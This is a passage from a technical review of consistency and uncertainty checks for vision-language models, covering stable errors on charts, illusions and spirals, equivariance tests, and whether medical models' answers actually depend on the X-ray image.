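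Those counts also show that accuracy rises with agreement. The 7B model was right on 47% of items when five of the eight drawings produced the same answer, 58% when six did, 81% when seven did and 91% when all eight did. Keeping only the unanimous items would give 41% coverage and a risk of about 10%. For the other two models, coverage would be 36% and 27%, with risks of 14% and 8%. As with question 6 in the imaginary example, there is no stricter threshold, so a user who needs a risk of 5% can't get it from agreement on eight drawings alone.

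Khanbayov and Kurban prove that a consistency threshold can guarantee a right answer if the model's errors are spread out enough. For example, if no wrong answer makes up more than half of the model's errors on a question, then any answer it would give on more than half of all possible drawings must be right. But this assumption often fails. On 27% to 31% of the questions whose most common answer was wrong, the model's errors were all the same wrong answer, so no threshold could guarantee a right one.

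The better signal also depended on the type of chart. On charts with logarithmic axes, agreement had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.84 for probability. On scatter plots, where the models' most common answer was often wrong, probability did better, with 0.90 compared with 0.80 for agreement.

Rewording questions has had more modest results. Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, used each signal to decide whether to trust an answer and counted how often that decision was correct. On Dyn-VQA, whose questions need outside facts and several steps, resampling gave the correct decision for 54% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers, and rewording gave it for 80%. But on two other benchmarks, rewording changed Qwen's figure by less than a percentage point. For LLaVA-1.5 and DeepSeek-VL2, rewording never raised the figure by more than a point and sometimes lowered it. Ding and colleagues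 suggest that Qwen tended to repeat its wrong answers when resampled, while the other two models already varied theirs.

Even the 80% is unimpressive, because Qwen got only about 18% of the Dyn-VQA questions right in a related run, so a rule that rejected every answer would have been correct about 82% of the time. Comparing Qwen's answers with those of the other two models worked better than rewording on all three benchmarks, which fits the earlier finding that small models' stability can help predict which of Gemini's answers are right.

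A larger change is to take the question apart. Yang, Yan and Agrawal (2024), in *Decompose and Compare Consistency*, split each question into four to six simpler ones on average and had the model answer them. Then either the same model or a separate language model worked out a final answer from the parts. If it matched the direct answer, they trusted the direct answer. The table gives the share of wrong decisions, averaged over six benchmarks:

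| Model | Trust every answer | Probability | Four rewordings | Best decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50% | 37% | 34% | 31% |
| Idefics2-8B | 40% | 36% | 36% | 31% |
| InternVL1.5 | 32% | 28% | 32% | 27% |

For InternVL1.5, the most accurate of the three models, checking four rewordings was no better than trusting every answer. Decomposition did best for all three, but each had a different best version, and a user without labelled examples wouldn't know which to pick. Asking the models to state their own confidence led to wrong decisions 37% to 51% of the time.

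### Weakest where models struggle

Uncertainty measures are most useful where a model makes many errors, but they often work worst there. Fazla and colleagues broke down the results of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, their most accurate model, by type of medical image. The model answered 69% of questions about MRI scans correctly, and the uncertainty measures worked best on those questions. On endoscopy images and tissue slides, it was right only about a third of the time, and no measure, including agreement, had an AUROC above about 0.6. This pattern resembles Khan and Fu's result on adversarial questions. For Molmo-7B, however, the probability of the chosen letter tended to work better on image types where the model was less accurate.

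Fazla and colleagues then replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct", which became the right answer. Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 points, depending on the model, but average uncertainty rarely rose to match and sometimes fell. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) describes a similar problem with video, where a model's confidence drops too little as the visual evidence gets worse. A threshold that gives a risk of 10% on ordinary questions may therefore give a much higher risk on unusual ones.

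### What each check costs

| Check | Calls to the answering model | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 1 | Access to the probabilities |
| Asking the model how sure it is | 1 or 2 | Nothing |
| Five generated questions | 6 | A small question generator |
| Decomposition, one round | About 6 to 8 | A model to write the simpler questions |
| Eight redrawn charts | 8 | The data behind the chart |
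| Ten random tries | 10 or 11 | Nothing |

Fewer calls give a weaker signal. In Khanbayov and Kurban's experiment, agreement had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75 with two drawings, 0.78 to 0.85 with four, and 0.82 to 0.91 with eight. Extra calls can also improve the answer. Taking the most common answer or the median number across eight drawings raised accuracy by about six points over a single drawing. Using only two drawings lowered accuracy by two or three points compared with one.

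Measuring agreement takes more computation with reasoning models, because each try includes a full line of reasoning, but it is also most useful for these models. The tries can run at the same time, so the user pays more but doesn't necessarily wait much longer. An option that takes less computation is to ask the model whether its answer is correct and measure the probability of "yes". When Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned step by step, this method scored 0.56 for ranking its MathVista answers, against 0.68 for agreement across ten tries. On the Pet images it scored 0.31, slightly better than the 0.26 for agreement.

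Rodriguez and Rohrbach criticise Khan and Fu's method for its heavy computation, its coarse scores and its low coverage when a user will accept few errors. They train a separate model with 4 billion parameters to judge answers. The answering model zooms in on the parts of the picture it relies on, and the judge scores whether these show the right place and support the answer. On AdVQA, this let Gemini 3 Pro answer 33% of questions at a risk of 10%, though a simpler judge trained only on whether answers were correct achieved almost the same coverage. For OpenAI's o3, coverage was only 8%. The judge needs one call per answer and worked on models it hadn't seen in training, but training it requires labelled examples, which a consistency check doesn't need.

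## How often are stable answers wrong, and which errors can consistency tests not detect?

In published tests, between about 6% and about 75% of the answers that passed a consistency check were wrong. The rate depends on how hard the questions are and on whether the model's mistakes come from guessing or from consistent misreading.

### Repeated mistakes about pictures

Optical illusions produce many stable errors, probably because models have learned the usual answers. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used a program to draw 27 classic illusions. In one, the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. The researchers asked 15 models two opposite questions about each image, such as "Are the two targets the same?" and "Are the two targets different?"

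GPT-5 answered 92% of the pairs consistently, with one "yes" and one "no". Both answers were right for 61% of all pairs and wrong for 31%, so about a third of its consistent pairs were wrong. Each inconsistent pair had one wrong answer, so almost nine in ten of GPT-5's wrong answers were in consistent pairs. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, about 44% of the consistent pairs were wrong.

These rates are high partly because of the choice of images. Sun and colleagues also drew altered versions of the illusions in which the usual answer is wrong, for example with circles that really do differ in size, and used ten for each original. GPT-5 was right on 92% of the original illusions but only 4% of the altered ones. When the researchers removed the surrounding pattern that causes the illusion, GPT-5 was right on 97% of the originals and 52% of the altered versions. So the model had some trouble detecting the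 differences even without the illusion, but the familiar illusion lowered its accuracy much further.

Sun and colleagues also told GPT-5 to ignore its prior knowledge and compare the shapes carefully. On illusions of size, this raised its accuracy by 64 points on the altered images and lowered it by 84 points on the originals. The instruction may just have changed the model's default answer from "the same" to "different", because a model that was comparing sizes should have stayed accurate on the originals. Sun and colleagues instead take the improvement on the altered images as a sign that the model can detect the difference once it stops relying on memory.

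In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) asked the ordinary chat apps for Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini to read eye-test charts on which every symbol is a letter E pointing left, right, up or down. On four of the charts, all 61 letters pointed the same way, so a consistent model should report one direction throughout. Gemini in its fast mode did this in 96% of trials, but only 43% of its readings were right.

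The charts with mixed directions raised Gemini's score to 43%. On the four uniform charts, it read nearly all the right-pointing letters correctly, but only 11% of the left-pointing ones, 1% of the downward ones and none of the upward ones. Its average on those four was a little over a quarter, about what it would have scored by giving the same direction for every chart.

This kind of consistency is weaker evidence than agreement across variants, since the model writes all 61 directions in one reply and may just repeat its earlier answers. But the experiment also used two prompts, one of which explained how to work out the direction, and Claude settled on the same direction under both for every uniform chart. In fast mode, it never read the upward letters correctly under either prompt and usually called them downward.

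When Wasif and colleagues sent the charts to Claude through the programming interface, with the longer prompt, it read every upward letter correctly. They can't tell why the result changed, because the chat app may process images differently and they didn't always record the exact model version.

Both of these studies had few possible answers, which makes it easy to repeat an error. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, found repeated errors even when there were far more. They drew spirals with eight differently coloured dots and asked six models to list the colours in order from the start. Each model saw each image three times. Among pairs of wrong lists a model gave for the same image, 42% were identical for Kimi-K3 and 74% for GLM-4.6V, with the other four models in between. Eight colours have 40,320 possible orders, so chance can't explain these matches.

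Where the turns of the spiral ran close together, most models tended to jump from one turn to the next and carry on from there. Jumping at the same place produces the same wrong list, which explains why the models repeated their wrong answers. People got 98.6% of the tightest spirals right, while GPT-5.4 got 20%. Since the image and the question stayed the same, these results show that asking again would miss many of the errors, but not whether shifting the image or rewording the question would miss them too.

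### Why most errors can be among the trusted answers

Tests on deliberately hard pictures are a poor guide to how many errors a consistency check misses in ordinary use. The best counts come from a text-only study. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on a total of 800 finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering the options, and made three variants for each kind of change. Each observation covers one question under one kind of change, with four answers to compare. They counted an observation as consistent if its agreement score was at least 0.8 out of 1.

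| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones (34% versus 6%), so consistency was informative about accuracy. Yet 60% of all errors were in the consistent group, because it was almost nine times as large.

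More generally, if a share c of the answers is consistent, most of the errors will be among them whenever

(error rate of inconsistent answers) / (error rate of consistent answers) < c / (1 − c).

In the finance study, the left side is 5.8 and the right side is 8.7. Answers changed far more often when Qwen2.5-VL-7B was tested on NaturalBench, where the left side is about 3 and the right side is only 1.2, so most of its errors were unstable. The finance figure of 60% therefore reflects how rarely the answers changed as much as how well consistency tracks correctness. As models become more stable, a growing share of their errors will fall in the trusted group, even if consistency tracks correctness just as well.

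A user who accepted only the consistent answers would have set aside 10% of all answers and lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, whereas setting aside 10% at random would not have lowered it. Whether lowering the rate by a third justifies three extra queries per question depends on how serious an error would be, but treating the accepted answers as verified would be a mistake.

The study also concludes that a stricter threshold wouldn't help, because the number of stable errors hardly changes as the threshold rises from 0.6 to 1. For multiple-choice questions, this lack of change follows from the formula for the score, 1 − H / log n, where H is the entropy of the answers and n is the number of answers, which is four here. The score is 1 if all four answers match and 0.59 if three match, with no possible score in between. Any threshold above 0.59 therefore already requires all four to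 match, and raising it further changes nothing. A stricter test would use more variants, or require agreement under several kinds of change at once.

The same arithmetic affects another of the study's main results, that in 78% of stable errors the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova read this as evidence of fixed wrong preferences, but the 78% is probably just the share of stable errors that came from multiple-choice questions, where a score of 0.8 guarantees identical answers. The answers varied in the other 271 stable errors, and exactly 271 stable errors came from FinQA, the only one of the four datasets with free-form numerical answers. Those answers may have differed only in how the models wrote them.

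Agreement is a much weaker sign of correctness on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that 48% of one leading model's high-agreement answers were wrong on *GPQA*, a text-only set of graduate-level science questions. The table shows the main results on one scale.

| Test | What had to match | Consistent answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finance questions, two models (text-only) | Four answers under one kind of change | 6% |
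| NaturalBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Answers to all altered images and rewordings | 11% |
| Redrawn charts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | At least six of eight drawings | 16% |
| Illusions, GPT-5 | Answers to opposite questions | 34% |
| GPQA, a leading model (text-only) | At least 80% agreement | 48% |

### Larger models and shared mistakes

Evidence from text-only models suggests that stable errors are harder to get rid of than unstable ones. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled replies all gave the same wrong answer as the model's standard reply. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

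As models get larger, a greater share of their errors will pass a consistency check. Their stable answers may still be more reliable than a smaller model's, because larger models also give more right answers. If many of these are stable, errors may make up a smaller share of all stable answers.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods separate self-consistent errors from right answers. A method that measures how much the answers vary had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent ones. The low figures are almost guaranteed, because the researchers selected errors on which every try agreed, and no right answer can look more consistent than that. The poor result for the model's own probabilities, 0.46 to 0.63, is more informative. It means that someone who switches from consistency to confidence will still miss many of these errors.

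A classifier trained on the model's internal representations did better, at 0.75 to 0.86. Adding the representations of a second model, which read the same answer, raised this to between 0.81 and 0.93. Both methods need labelled training examples.

The second model helps because different models often make different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But errors overlap much more on multiple-choice questions about pictures. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 such questions. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. Shuffling the answers between questions reduced this to 26% to 27%.

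The 9.6% and the 64% to 74% aren't directly comparable because the MMStar figure leaves out questions that one of the two models got right, and a four-option question has only three wrong answers. Still, a second model is not an independent check. In the finance study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both wrong on 282 of 4,264 shared items. If their errors were unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 45. Much of this overlap may arise because the same questions are hard for both models.

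### When the answer key is wrong

Some apparent stable errors may be mistakes in the answer key. On 134 MMStar questions (8.9%), all the readable answers from the three models were the same option, but the key gave a different one. Degtiarev and colleagues call these questions candidates for review, since the models could also share a mistake. They didn't have people check the questions.

Faulty answer keys matter more for stable errors than for errors in general. A model that knows the right answer will usually give it every time, so a faulty key makes a stable right answer look like a stable error. If the key were wrong for one in every hundred stable answers, and the model were right on all of those, a measured error rate of 6% would correspond to a true rate of 5%.

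This can't explain the repeated errors on eye charts, spirals and illusions, where the researchers drew the pictures themselves and knew the right answers.

### Which errors pass which tests

In *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, Khanbayov and Kurban work out exactly which repeated mistakes a consistency test can detect. They consider systematic errors, which follow a fixed rule e whatever the style of the chart. If the right answer is a, the model reports e(a). For a model that always reads 10 too high, e(a) = a + 10.

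Now suppose someone edits the data behind the chart, and the right answer should change from a to φ(a). If the edit doubles every value, φ(a) = 2a. The model reported e(a) for the original chart, so the test expects it to report φ(e(a)) for the edited one. But the right answer is now φ(a), so the model reports e(φ(a)). The error therefore escapes exactly when

e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a)).

A consistency test misses an error when applying the error and then the chart edit gives the same result as applying the edit and then the error. In mathematical terms, the two operations commute. The test needs no answer key because it compares the model's answer about the edited chart only with the model's earlier answer.

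In an invariance test, such as redrawing the chart in another style, the right answer shouldn't change, so φ(a) = a. Both sides of the equation are then e(a), so the test can't detect any systematic error. More redrawings won't help, and neither will rewording the question if the model misreads the chart the same way each time. Taking the most common answer across redrawings doesn't correct these errors either, as Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge in their earlier chart study.

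Equivariance tests, which require the answer to change in a known way, can catch some of them. Take a bar with a true value of 20 and four imaginary readers:

| Reader | Original (20) | Redrawn (20) | Doubled (40) | 5 added (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads correctly | 20 | 20, passes | 40, passes | 25, passes |
| Adds 10 | 30 | 30, passes | 50 instead of 60, fails | 35, passes |
| Multiplies by 1.5 | 30 | 30, passes | 60, passes | 37.5 instead of 35, fails |
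| Always says 30 | 30 | 30, passes | 30 instead of 60, fails | 30 instead of 35, fails |

All four readers pass the redrawing test. Doubling the chart's values catches the reader who adds 10 but not the one who multiplies by 1.5, while adding 5 to the values catches the one who multiplies but not the one who adds. Either edit catches the reader who ignores the chart. Ignoring the image is a concern in practice, since *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) found that the medical models with the lowest flip rates most often gave the same answer without the image.

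Khanbayov and Kurban prove that two such edits are enough for any error that combines a scale and an offset, e(a) = αa + β. If an edit multiplies every value by c, the gap between the model's answer and the expected one is

(αca + β) − c(αa + β) = β(1 − c).

If an edit adds δ to every value, the gap is

(α(a + δ) + β) − (αa + β + δ) = δ(α − 1).

As long as c isn't 1 and δ isn't 0, both gaps are zero only if β = 0 and α = 1, which means the model reads correctly.

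The proof assumes that the error has this form, that it follows the same rule on the original and edited charts, and that the test compares answers exactly. The actual test allows a 5% difference, so some sizeable errors pass. For example, a reader that always adds 2 reads a bar of 20 as 22, a 10% error. When the bar is doubled to 40, the reader answers 42, which is within 5% of the consistent answer, 44. The edit that adds a constant can't detect a pure offset of any size.

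The rule also explains how GPT-5 could answer opposite questions consistently and still get both wrong. Reversing a question should turn "yes" into "no". A model that mistakes unequal circles for equal ones can pass this test with two wrong answers, because the test changes only the question and the mistake is about the picture. Changing the circles is a better test, because a model that recalls "the same" for every Ebbinghaus picture will repeat that answer when the circles differ, and fail.

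A similar test could rotate an eye chart a quarter turn and check whether every reported direction rotates with it. This would detect a model that always answers "right", but not one whose answers are always a quarter turn off.

### How well the tests work on charts

Khanbayov and Kurban tried their method on 900 chart questions with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For 623 of these, the model gave the same answer on at least six of eight redrawn charts. Its answer to the original chart was wrong for 97 of those 623 (16%), and redrawing did not detect these errors.

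The researchers then made up to three edits to the data or axes of each chart and flagged an answer if fewer than half of the edits produced the expected result. This caught 53.6% of the 97 errors. Redrawing caught none of them because the researchers had chosen errors that it missed. A fairer comparison is flagging answers by the probability of their words, which caught 25.8% at a threshold that raised as many false alarms as the edits did.

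The method wrongly flagged 14% of right answers. If it did so equally often among the stable answers, discarding every flagged answer would lower the error rate of the stable answers from 16% to about 9%. Elsewhere the paper reports a false-alarm rate of only 4% at the same threshold, on part of the data, which would lower the error rate to about 8%. The method also needs at most four calls to the model, compared with nine for redrawing.

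Across all 900 questions, redrawing alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.788, and the edits alone with 0.881. Taking the lower of the two scores for each answer raised the AUROC to 0.906. The combination does better because redrawing catches errors that depend on the chart's style, while the edits catch many that don't. On two other small open models, the combined score had AUROCs of 0.894 and 0.896.

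The average of 53.6% hides large differences between edits:

| Edit | Stable errors caught |
|---|---|
| Multiply the values | 57 of 64 |
| Add a constant | 48 of 64 |
| Delete the largest value | 4 of 24 |
| Swap two labels | 2 of 31 |
| Change the axis range | 13 of 97 |

Changing the axis range should not change the answer, so the theory predicts that this edit will catch no systematic errors. The 13 errors it did catch were presumably not fully systematic. The method caught all 37 stable errors on pie charts but only 1 of 30 on grouped bar charts, so its overall success depends heavily on the kind of chart. For 28 of the 97 errors, no edit revealed the mistake.

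Swapping two labels works badly because, as the theory shows, a model that confuses those labels can still pass. Suppose bar A is the tallest, but the model confuses A with B and answers "B". After the swap, B is the tallest. To pass, the model must change its answer from "B" to "A", and it does so because it still confuses the two. The swap also misses a confusion between C and D, since those labels stay where they are. Moving every label along by one place catches both mistakes.

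With six labels, there are 720 ways to match the labels a model reports to the real ones. A test that swaps two labels can't detect 48 of these, while one that shifts all six by one position can't detect 6. When Khanbayov and Kurban tried both tests on 150 charts with six labels, the swap caught 8 errors and the shift caught 66. They present this eightfold improvement as a close match to the ratio of 48 to 6, but the two ratios aren't comparable, because the theory's ratio counts errors missed and the experiment's counts errors caught. If every possible mix-up were equally common, the swap would catch about 93% of them and the shift about 99%. The match in numbers is therefore a coincidence, though the experiment is still good evidence that shifting all the labels works better.

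It is also unclear whether real errors follow the rules in the theory. The researchers sorted 200 wrong answers by hand into 151 scale or offset errors and 49 label mix-ups. The edits caught 92% of the scale and offset errors and 30% of the mix-ups. However, any single wrong number can be described as an offset from the right one, so this sorting can't show that the model would be off by the same amount or factor on another chart.

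Models were also 4 to 8 points more accurate on the charts with a constant added than on the originals. A model might misread the original and then read the edited chart correctly. The mismatch would still expose the error, but not for the reason given in the proof.

The main practical limit of these tests is that they need the data behind the chart, which someone has to recover first if the chart is published. In a small trial, Khanbayov and Kurban had one model extract the numbers from charts in ChartQA, a standard benchmark, which worked for 218 of 230 questions. They then redrew each chart with its original values and with doubled ones. GPT-4o's answers failed to double on 47.5% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4's on 22.0%. They don't report how many of these failures were wrong answers, but GPT-4o was wrong on 38.7% of the questions, so at least 8.8% of its answers must have been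 correct but still failed to double.

Photographs are harder still, because they have no table of numbers to edit. Mirroring a photograph should turn "left" into "right", and carefully removing an object can lower a count by one. But for most questions about photographs, no simple edit affects the right answer as predictably as doubling the numbers behind a chart.

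## Can an answer be stable without depending on the image?

A model that answers from the question alone passes every test that changes only the image, because its answer stays the same when the image is shifted, cropped or redrawn. If it also gives the same answer to different wordings of a question, it passes the rewording tests. Such a model can also be accurate. On a set of X-ray questions where 81% of the correct answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" has a flip rate of zero and is right 81% of the time.

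### How far models get without images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six benchmarks without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. That ratio isn't corrected for guessing. A model that gets 70% of yes/no questions right with the images, and 50% by guessing at random without them, has also kept 71% of its accuracy.

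Their most striking result came from a small text-only model, which they trained on the questions and answers, but not the images, from ReXVQA, a large set of chest X-ray questions. On new questions from the same set, the model beat the leading vision-language models and radiologists. Luck can't explain this, so the questions must have contained strong clues to their answers.

The strength of such clues varies widely between benchmarks. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), models scored above 95% on average on questions about ordinary pictures they couldn't see, but did much worse when the pictures went against common sense. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image lowered accuracy by 34 to 61 points even on the easiest version of the questions.

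A high score without images shows that a model could do well by ignoring them, but not that it ignores an image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Checking whether a model ignores the image requires comparing its answers to each question with and without it.

### Four kinds of answer

*Consistent but Dangerous*, by Binesh Sadanandan and Vahid Behzadan, combines this comparison with a consistency test. They used the published versions of two medical models, MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Rad, and three versions they had trained further to give consistent answers to reworded questions. Two of these were versions of MedGemma, one with 5 of its 34 layers adjusted and one with all 34, and the third was a version of LLaVA-Rad.

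The questions asked whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding, and each had five rewordings. There were 98 questions from MIMIC-CXR, an American collection, with about as many "yes" answers as "no". Another 861 came from PadChest, a Spanish collection, where 81% of the answers were "yes". The LLaVA-Rad results cover slightly fewer questions. For the text-only baseline, the researchers left the image out entirely and recorded the model's answer. They then sorted the answers into four classes:

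| | Answer changes without the image | Answer stays the same without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to every wording | Ideal | Dangerous |
| Different answers to some wordings | Fragile | Worst |

On PadChest, the published LLaVA-Rad had a flip rate per item of only 1.5%, but 98.5% of its answers were "dangerous" (stable, and the same without the image). The published MedGemma was at the opposite extreme, with a flip rate of 81.7% and 9.1% "dangerous" answers. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between the flip rate and the share of "dangerous" answers was −0.89.

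These answers were also hard to catch by checking confidence or accuracy. On PadChest, "dangerous" answers had lower average entropy than "fragile" ones, so a confidence threshold would tend to keep them. They were often more accurate too. For the MedGemma version with five adjusted layers, 99.6% of the "dangerous" answers were right, compared with 26.1% of the "ideal" ones. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that checks of accuracy, consistency and confidence would favour the models that rely least on the image.

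### What an unchanged answer proves

An answer that stays the same without the image may still have come from the image, so the class names overstate what the test can show. Suppose a model always guesses "yes" when it has no image, but reads every X-ray perfectly when it has one. On balanced yes/no questions, half of its answers will match its guesses, so the test will label half of them "dangerous". On PadChest, the share will be 81%.

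The problem is worse than that for the PadChest questions. When a yes/no answer changes, it goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so the published accuracy of each class is enough to work out how often each model was right without the image:

| Model, on PadChest | Flip rate | "Dangerous" answers | Right with image | Right without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, published | 82% | 9% | 42% | 98% |
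| MedGemma, 5 layers adjusted | 44% | 54% | 72% | 98% |
| MedGemma, all layers adjusted | 24% | 61% | 42% | 62% |
| LLaVA-Rad, published | 2% | 98.5% | 83% | 82% |
| LLaVA-Rad, trained further | 25% | 45% | 62% | 96% |

Three of the five models were right at least 96% of the time without the image, far more often than if they had always answered "yes", so most of the answers must be predictable from the wording of the questions. Even if the published MedGemma read every X-ray perfectly, its answers would match its text-only answers 98% of the time, and the test would label nearly all of those matches "dangerous".

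This also explains the odd accuracy pattern. An "ideal" answer, by definition, differs from the text-only answer. If the text-only answer is right 98% of the time, nearly every answer that differs from it must be wrong. The published MedGemma was right on only 6% of its "ideal" answers, so when the image changed its answer on this dataset, the change was usually for the worse.

The correlation of −0.89 also follows partly from how "dangerous" answers are defined. They are a subset of the stable ones, so if a model has a flip rate of 82%, at most 18% of its answers can be dangerous. If exactly 70% of every model's stable answers stayed the same without the image, the correlation would be −1, even though all the models' stable answers relied on the image equally.

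A fairer comparison counts all answers that stay the same without the image, whether or not they are stable. Using the published counts, the correlation with the flip rate is then −0.83. The share of stable answers that stay the same without the image has a correlation of −0.57 with the flip rate. With ten points, the 95% interval for this second correlation runs from about −0.88 to 0.10, and the points aren't independent because they come from five versions each of two models. So there is some evidence that the more consistent versions relied less on the image, but it is much weaker than the correlation of −0.89 suggests.

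The extreme case holds despite these objections. A model's accuracy with the image can exceed its accuracy without it by at most the share of answers that change. LLaVA-Rad changed its answer on only 5 of 732 PadChest questions when the image was removed, so the X-rays could have added at most 0.7 percentage points to its accuracy. Nearly a fifth of the correct answers were "no", and a model that was reading the X-rays should have answered far more of those questions correctly. All five answers that changed were correct with the image, but they also changed when the question was reworded, so keeping only the stable answers would have discarded every answer for which the image made a difference.

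A further check supports the general direction of the result. When Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced each X-ray with random ones from the same collection, 78% to 97% of "dangerous" answers stayed the same, compared with 26% to 77% of "ideal" ones, depending on the model and dataset. The check is better evidence about "yes" answers than about "no" answers, because a random patient usually won't have the finding in question, so "no" will often still be correct.

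Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, agree that a model's output can't show whether it used the image, so they looked at the internal activations of two open models. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from activations recorded with the image present, whether the model would respond in nearly the same way without it. On matched rewordings of the same question about the same image, a linear classifier was typically right 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ambiguity remains, because the classifiers' training labels came from comparing responses with and without the image.

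### Consistency and image use can rise together

Sadanandan and Behzadan also built a larger benchmark, described in Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, with 26,850 chest X-ray questions and 92,856 rewordings. For three models, they compared flip rates with two measures of image use on 2,499 questions:

| Model | Items with a flip | Same answer to a blank image | Different answer to another patient's X-ray |
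|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9% | 85% | 20% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18% | 66% | 31% |
| CheXagent | 28% | 71% | 26% |

The two MedGemma models fit the idea that greater consistency comes with less use of the image. CheXagent doesn't, since it flipped its answers most often but depended on the image less than MedGemma-4B did.

The same work also reports an opposite case, in which a model became both more consistent and slightly more dependent on the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan found a feature inside MedGemma-4B that responds to formal phrasing, such as "Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?" rather than "Does this show a big heart?" Switching it off reduced the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8%. The share of answers that matched those to a blank image also fell, from 66.4% to 63.1%.

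They also examined 200 PadChest questions where radiologists had marked the finding on the X-ray. When the answer was stable, 14.2% of the model's attention fell inside the marked area, compared with 8.4% when it flipped. Attention is an imperfect guide to what a model uses. But if the difference is real, stable answers may be more likely than unstable ones to depend on the relevant part of the image, even if more consistent models rely on images less.

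### Newer models, and two ways to take the image away

These models are small or specialised. In August 2026, SAIL Lab (2026), which maintains PSF-Med, added GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 to its leaderboard. It tested them on only the 500 hardest questions from each collection, chosen because models' answers to them tended to flip. The results therefore can't show how often the newer models flip on ordinary questions, and the lab warns against comparing their flip rates with those of models tested on the full set.

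They can still show whether models with similar consistency differ in their use of the image. The detailed results from SAIL Lab for MIMIC-CXR include a run without the image and a run with another patient's X-ray:

| Model | Stable items | Unchanged, no image | Unchanged, another patient's image | Right, own image | Right, no image | Right, another patient's image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
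| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82% | 38% | 68% | 71% | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83% | 72% | 72% | 64% | 63% | 56% |
| Kimi K3 | 84% | 52% | 61% | 67% | 43% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76% | 59% | 58% | 68% | 55% | 57% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 (with adaptive thinking on) were almost equally consistent, but they differed greatly in the text-only baseline. Without the image, Sol changed most of its answers and its accuracy fell by 26 points. Opus 5 kept most of its answers, and its accuracy barely fell.

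Much of this difference disappeared when the models got another patient's X-ray instead of no image. Sol kept 68% of its answers and Opus 5 kept 72%, and having the right patient's X-ray raised accuracy by about 9 points for Sol and 8 for Opus 5. Removing the image had changed Sol's default answer, cutting its "yes" responses from 72% of the questions to 17%, perhaps because it wouldn't confirm a finding it couldn't see. So an answer can change when the image is removed even if it depends little on what the image shows.

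Other studies have also found that results depend on how the image is removed. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026), which tests driving decisions rather than VQA, a small model kept 90% of its decisions when a grey rectangle replaced the view of the road, but only 10% when there was no image. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. Comparing accuracy with the real image and with a shuffled one, as *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) does, can reduce this problem because the model receives an image both times.

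Sol's results on PadChest are a real example of the perfect-reader objection. Sol gave the same answer without the image on 74% of the questions, and over three-quarters of its stable answers would count as "dangerous". Yet the image raised its accuracy from 63% to 88%. Sol almost always answered "no" without an X-ray, and "no" was often correct.

On MIMIC-CXR, Sol was right on 77% of the "dangerous" answers and Opus 5 on 70%, both somewhat above their overall accuracy. When a model gives the same answer with and without the image, that may be mild evidence that the answer is right.

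The lab repeated identical requests only for GPT-5-mini, which changed 7.5% of its MIMIC-CXR answers, so some of the other models' changes are probably random too. On VinDr-CXR, the third collection, every correct answer is "yes", so accuracy there doesn't measure how well a model reads the images. The lab also says its earlier scripts wrongly set every reference answer to "yes", so accuracy figures from those scripts for models such as GPT-5-mini are unreliable.

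### Blurring the part that matters

Removing the whole image is a crude test. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* blurs only the part that a question asks about, such as the spoon for "Is there a spoon in the image?", and measures how far the model's probabilities move. If p(w) is the probability of each possible next word with the original image and q(w) is its probability with the blurred one, the sensitivity is

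Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w)).

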